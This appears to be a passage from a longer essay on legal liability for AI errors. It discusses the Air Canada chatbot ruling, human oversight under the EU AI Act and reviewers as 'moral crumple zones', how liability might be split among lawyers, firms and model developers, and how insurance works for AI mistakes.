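Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this in February 2024. It understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest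 and fees.

The tribunal decides small claims and doesn't bind other courts, but the principle is sensible because Air Canada could test its chatbot against its own fare rules far more easily than each customer could. The amount awarded, however, gives the airline little reason to do so. If one misled customer in 50 makes a claim, each wrong answer costs the airline about C$13 on average. A regulator that could fine the airline for the pattern of errors would give it a stronger reason to test.

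### A safeguard, or someone to blame?

The European Union has gone further than most governments in requiring human oversight. Article 14 of its AI Act covers systems classified as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, known as automation bias. Firms that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

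The National Law Review reports in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (2026) that an amendment postponed these high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A law firm's use of a model to review supply contracts isn't on the list, so Article 14 will probably never apply to the notice period.

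Few laws name automation bias, and the Act's requirements on training and authority address real weaknesses. But awareness of the bias is a low standard, since flawed advice still misled the Lahore doctors after their training in AI. The Act also doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, so a firm could appoint a well-qualified reviewer, give her too much to review, and still appear to comply.

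Suppose a reviewer has eight hours to approve 60 drafts, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. She can check 24 of them. If she catches 80% of the errors in those and approves the rest unchecked, she catches 32% of the errors overall, while all 60 drafts carry her approval. Threatening her with a fine would not give her more time. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, the reviewer takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

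Elish's description doesn't fit Rollo or Aarons well. Both were qualified to check their briefs, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone prevented them. It fits the paralegal better, and Will was right not to let the blame shift to them. A lawyer in another Delaware case is a borderline example. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that he received the brief, which contained false authorities, at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers involved had broken the rules of professional conduct, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only the other two.

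That seems fair to someone with little time, though he could also have refused to file the brief. Whether a reviewer is a safeguard depends largely on whether she can refuse. If she can send drafts back, ask for more time or decline to sign, then making her liable gives her a reason to do so, and the firm has to hire more reviewers or produce fewer drafts. If she would lose her job for refusing, liability only determines who suffers when an error gets through. A firm can tell which kind of reviewer it has by counting how many drafts she rejects and how many planted errors she catches. Even a well-qualified reviewer isn't protecting the client if she approves everything within two minutes.

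### Users, deployers and developers

The lawyer who approved the review, the firm that gave her the model, and the company that built it could each be liable when the manufacturer misses his notice date. Economists generally recommend placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but each of these parties can prevent different errors.

| Who pays | What they can change | Main weakness |
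|---|---|---|
| The person who signs | Whether she opens the contract | She can't set her own workload or improve the model, and may be unable to cover a large loss |
| The firm that deploys the model | The choice of model, the documents it receives, outside checks and reviewers' time | It may adopt policies that look good to a judge but change little |
| The developer | The error rate, and how often the model abstains or flags doubt | It doesn't know what each answer is for or how much an error would cost |

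It seems best to hold the firm responsible first, because it has the most control over how the model is used. It can give the model the signed contract instead of a memo, require quotations of key terms and decide how many drafts each lawyer reviews. Firms already answer for a trainee's mistakes in much the same way, so this would treat using a model like using a human assistant. The signer should still face personal penalties for dishonesty or for not checking when she could have.

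Will spared the Delaware firm, but if a policy and a training record are enough to escape liability, firms will buy them whether or not they prevent errors. As Brinsa puts it, "The training protected the firm. It didn't protect the brief." But a firm that gets no credit for its precautions has less reason to take any. A judge could instead give credit for evidence that the precautions work, such as records of completed citation checks or results of tests with planted errors. Will took a step in that direction by asking about the citation check.

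Developers are harder to hold liable. They usually tell customers in their terms to verify the output, and courts may give weight to such warnings, even though a general warning does little to help a reader find the false sentence. In 2025, a judge in Georgia rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. She relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong.

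New EU product liability rules treat software as a product, so a developer may have to pay if defective software sold after 9 December 2026 injures someone or damages their property. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim, so a manufacturer stuck in a supply contract couldn't use them to recover its losses.

There is a reasonable case for this caution, because a developer that had to pay for every wrong answer would have to price trivia questions to cover the risk of errors about billion-dollar contracts, or refuse to answer both. Holding developers to specific promises would be more practical. If a developer sells a contract tool on the claim that it gives a matching quotation for every notice period, a customer should be able to recover his loss when it doesn't.

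### Insurance

Someone who is liable may still be unable to pay. A solo lawyer whose mistake costs a client $500,000 may not have the money, which is one reason lawyers buy professional indemnity insurance. The insurer collects small premiums from many lawyers and uses them to pay the few large claims.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to check. Suppose a wrong contract review costs a firm $50,000, 1% of reviews are wrong, and a $50 check catches 80% of the errors. Without insurance, each check saves the firm $400 on average, so the firm pays for it. If the firm's policy covers everything above the first $5,000, each check saves the firm only $40, so it stops checking. An insurer can respond by making the firm pay more of each loss, or by requiring checks as a condition of cover and auditing them. Insurers would then act as private regulators, perhaps more attentive than courts, which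 see only the errors that opponents report.

To set a premium, however, an insurer needs to know how often errors happen and how much they cost, and Charlotin's database can't provide either figure. Language models also break the assumption that one lawyer's mistake doesn't make other lawyers more likely to err. If thousands of firms use the same model and an update makes it misread notice clauses, they could all make claims in the same year. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

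Others sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that a company called Armilla had begun offering it through Lloyd's of London. A policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but not for a mistake within the expected 5%. Customers are covered for a sudden decline they could hardly have planned for, but still have to deal with the errors they knew about when they bought the chatbot. To make a claim, they have to show that accuracy has fallen, so they still have to pay someone to check a sample of the answers.
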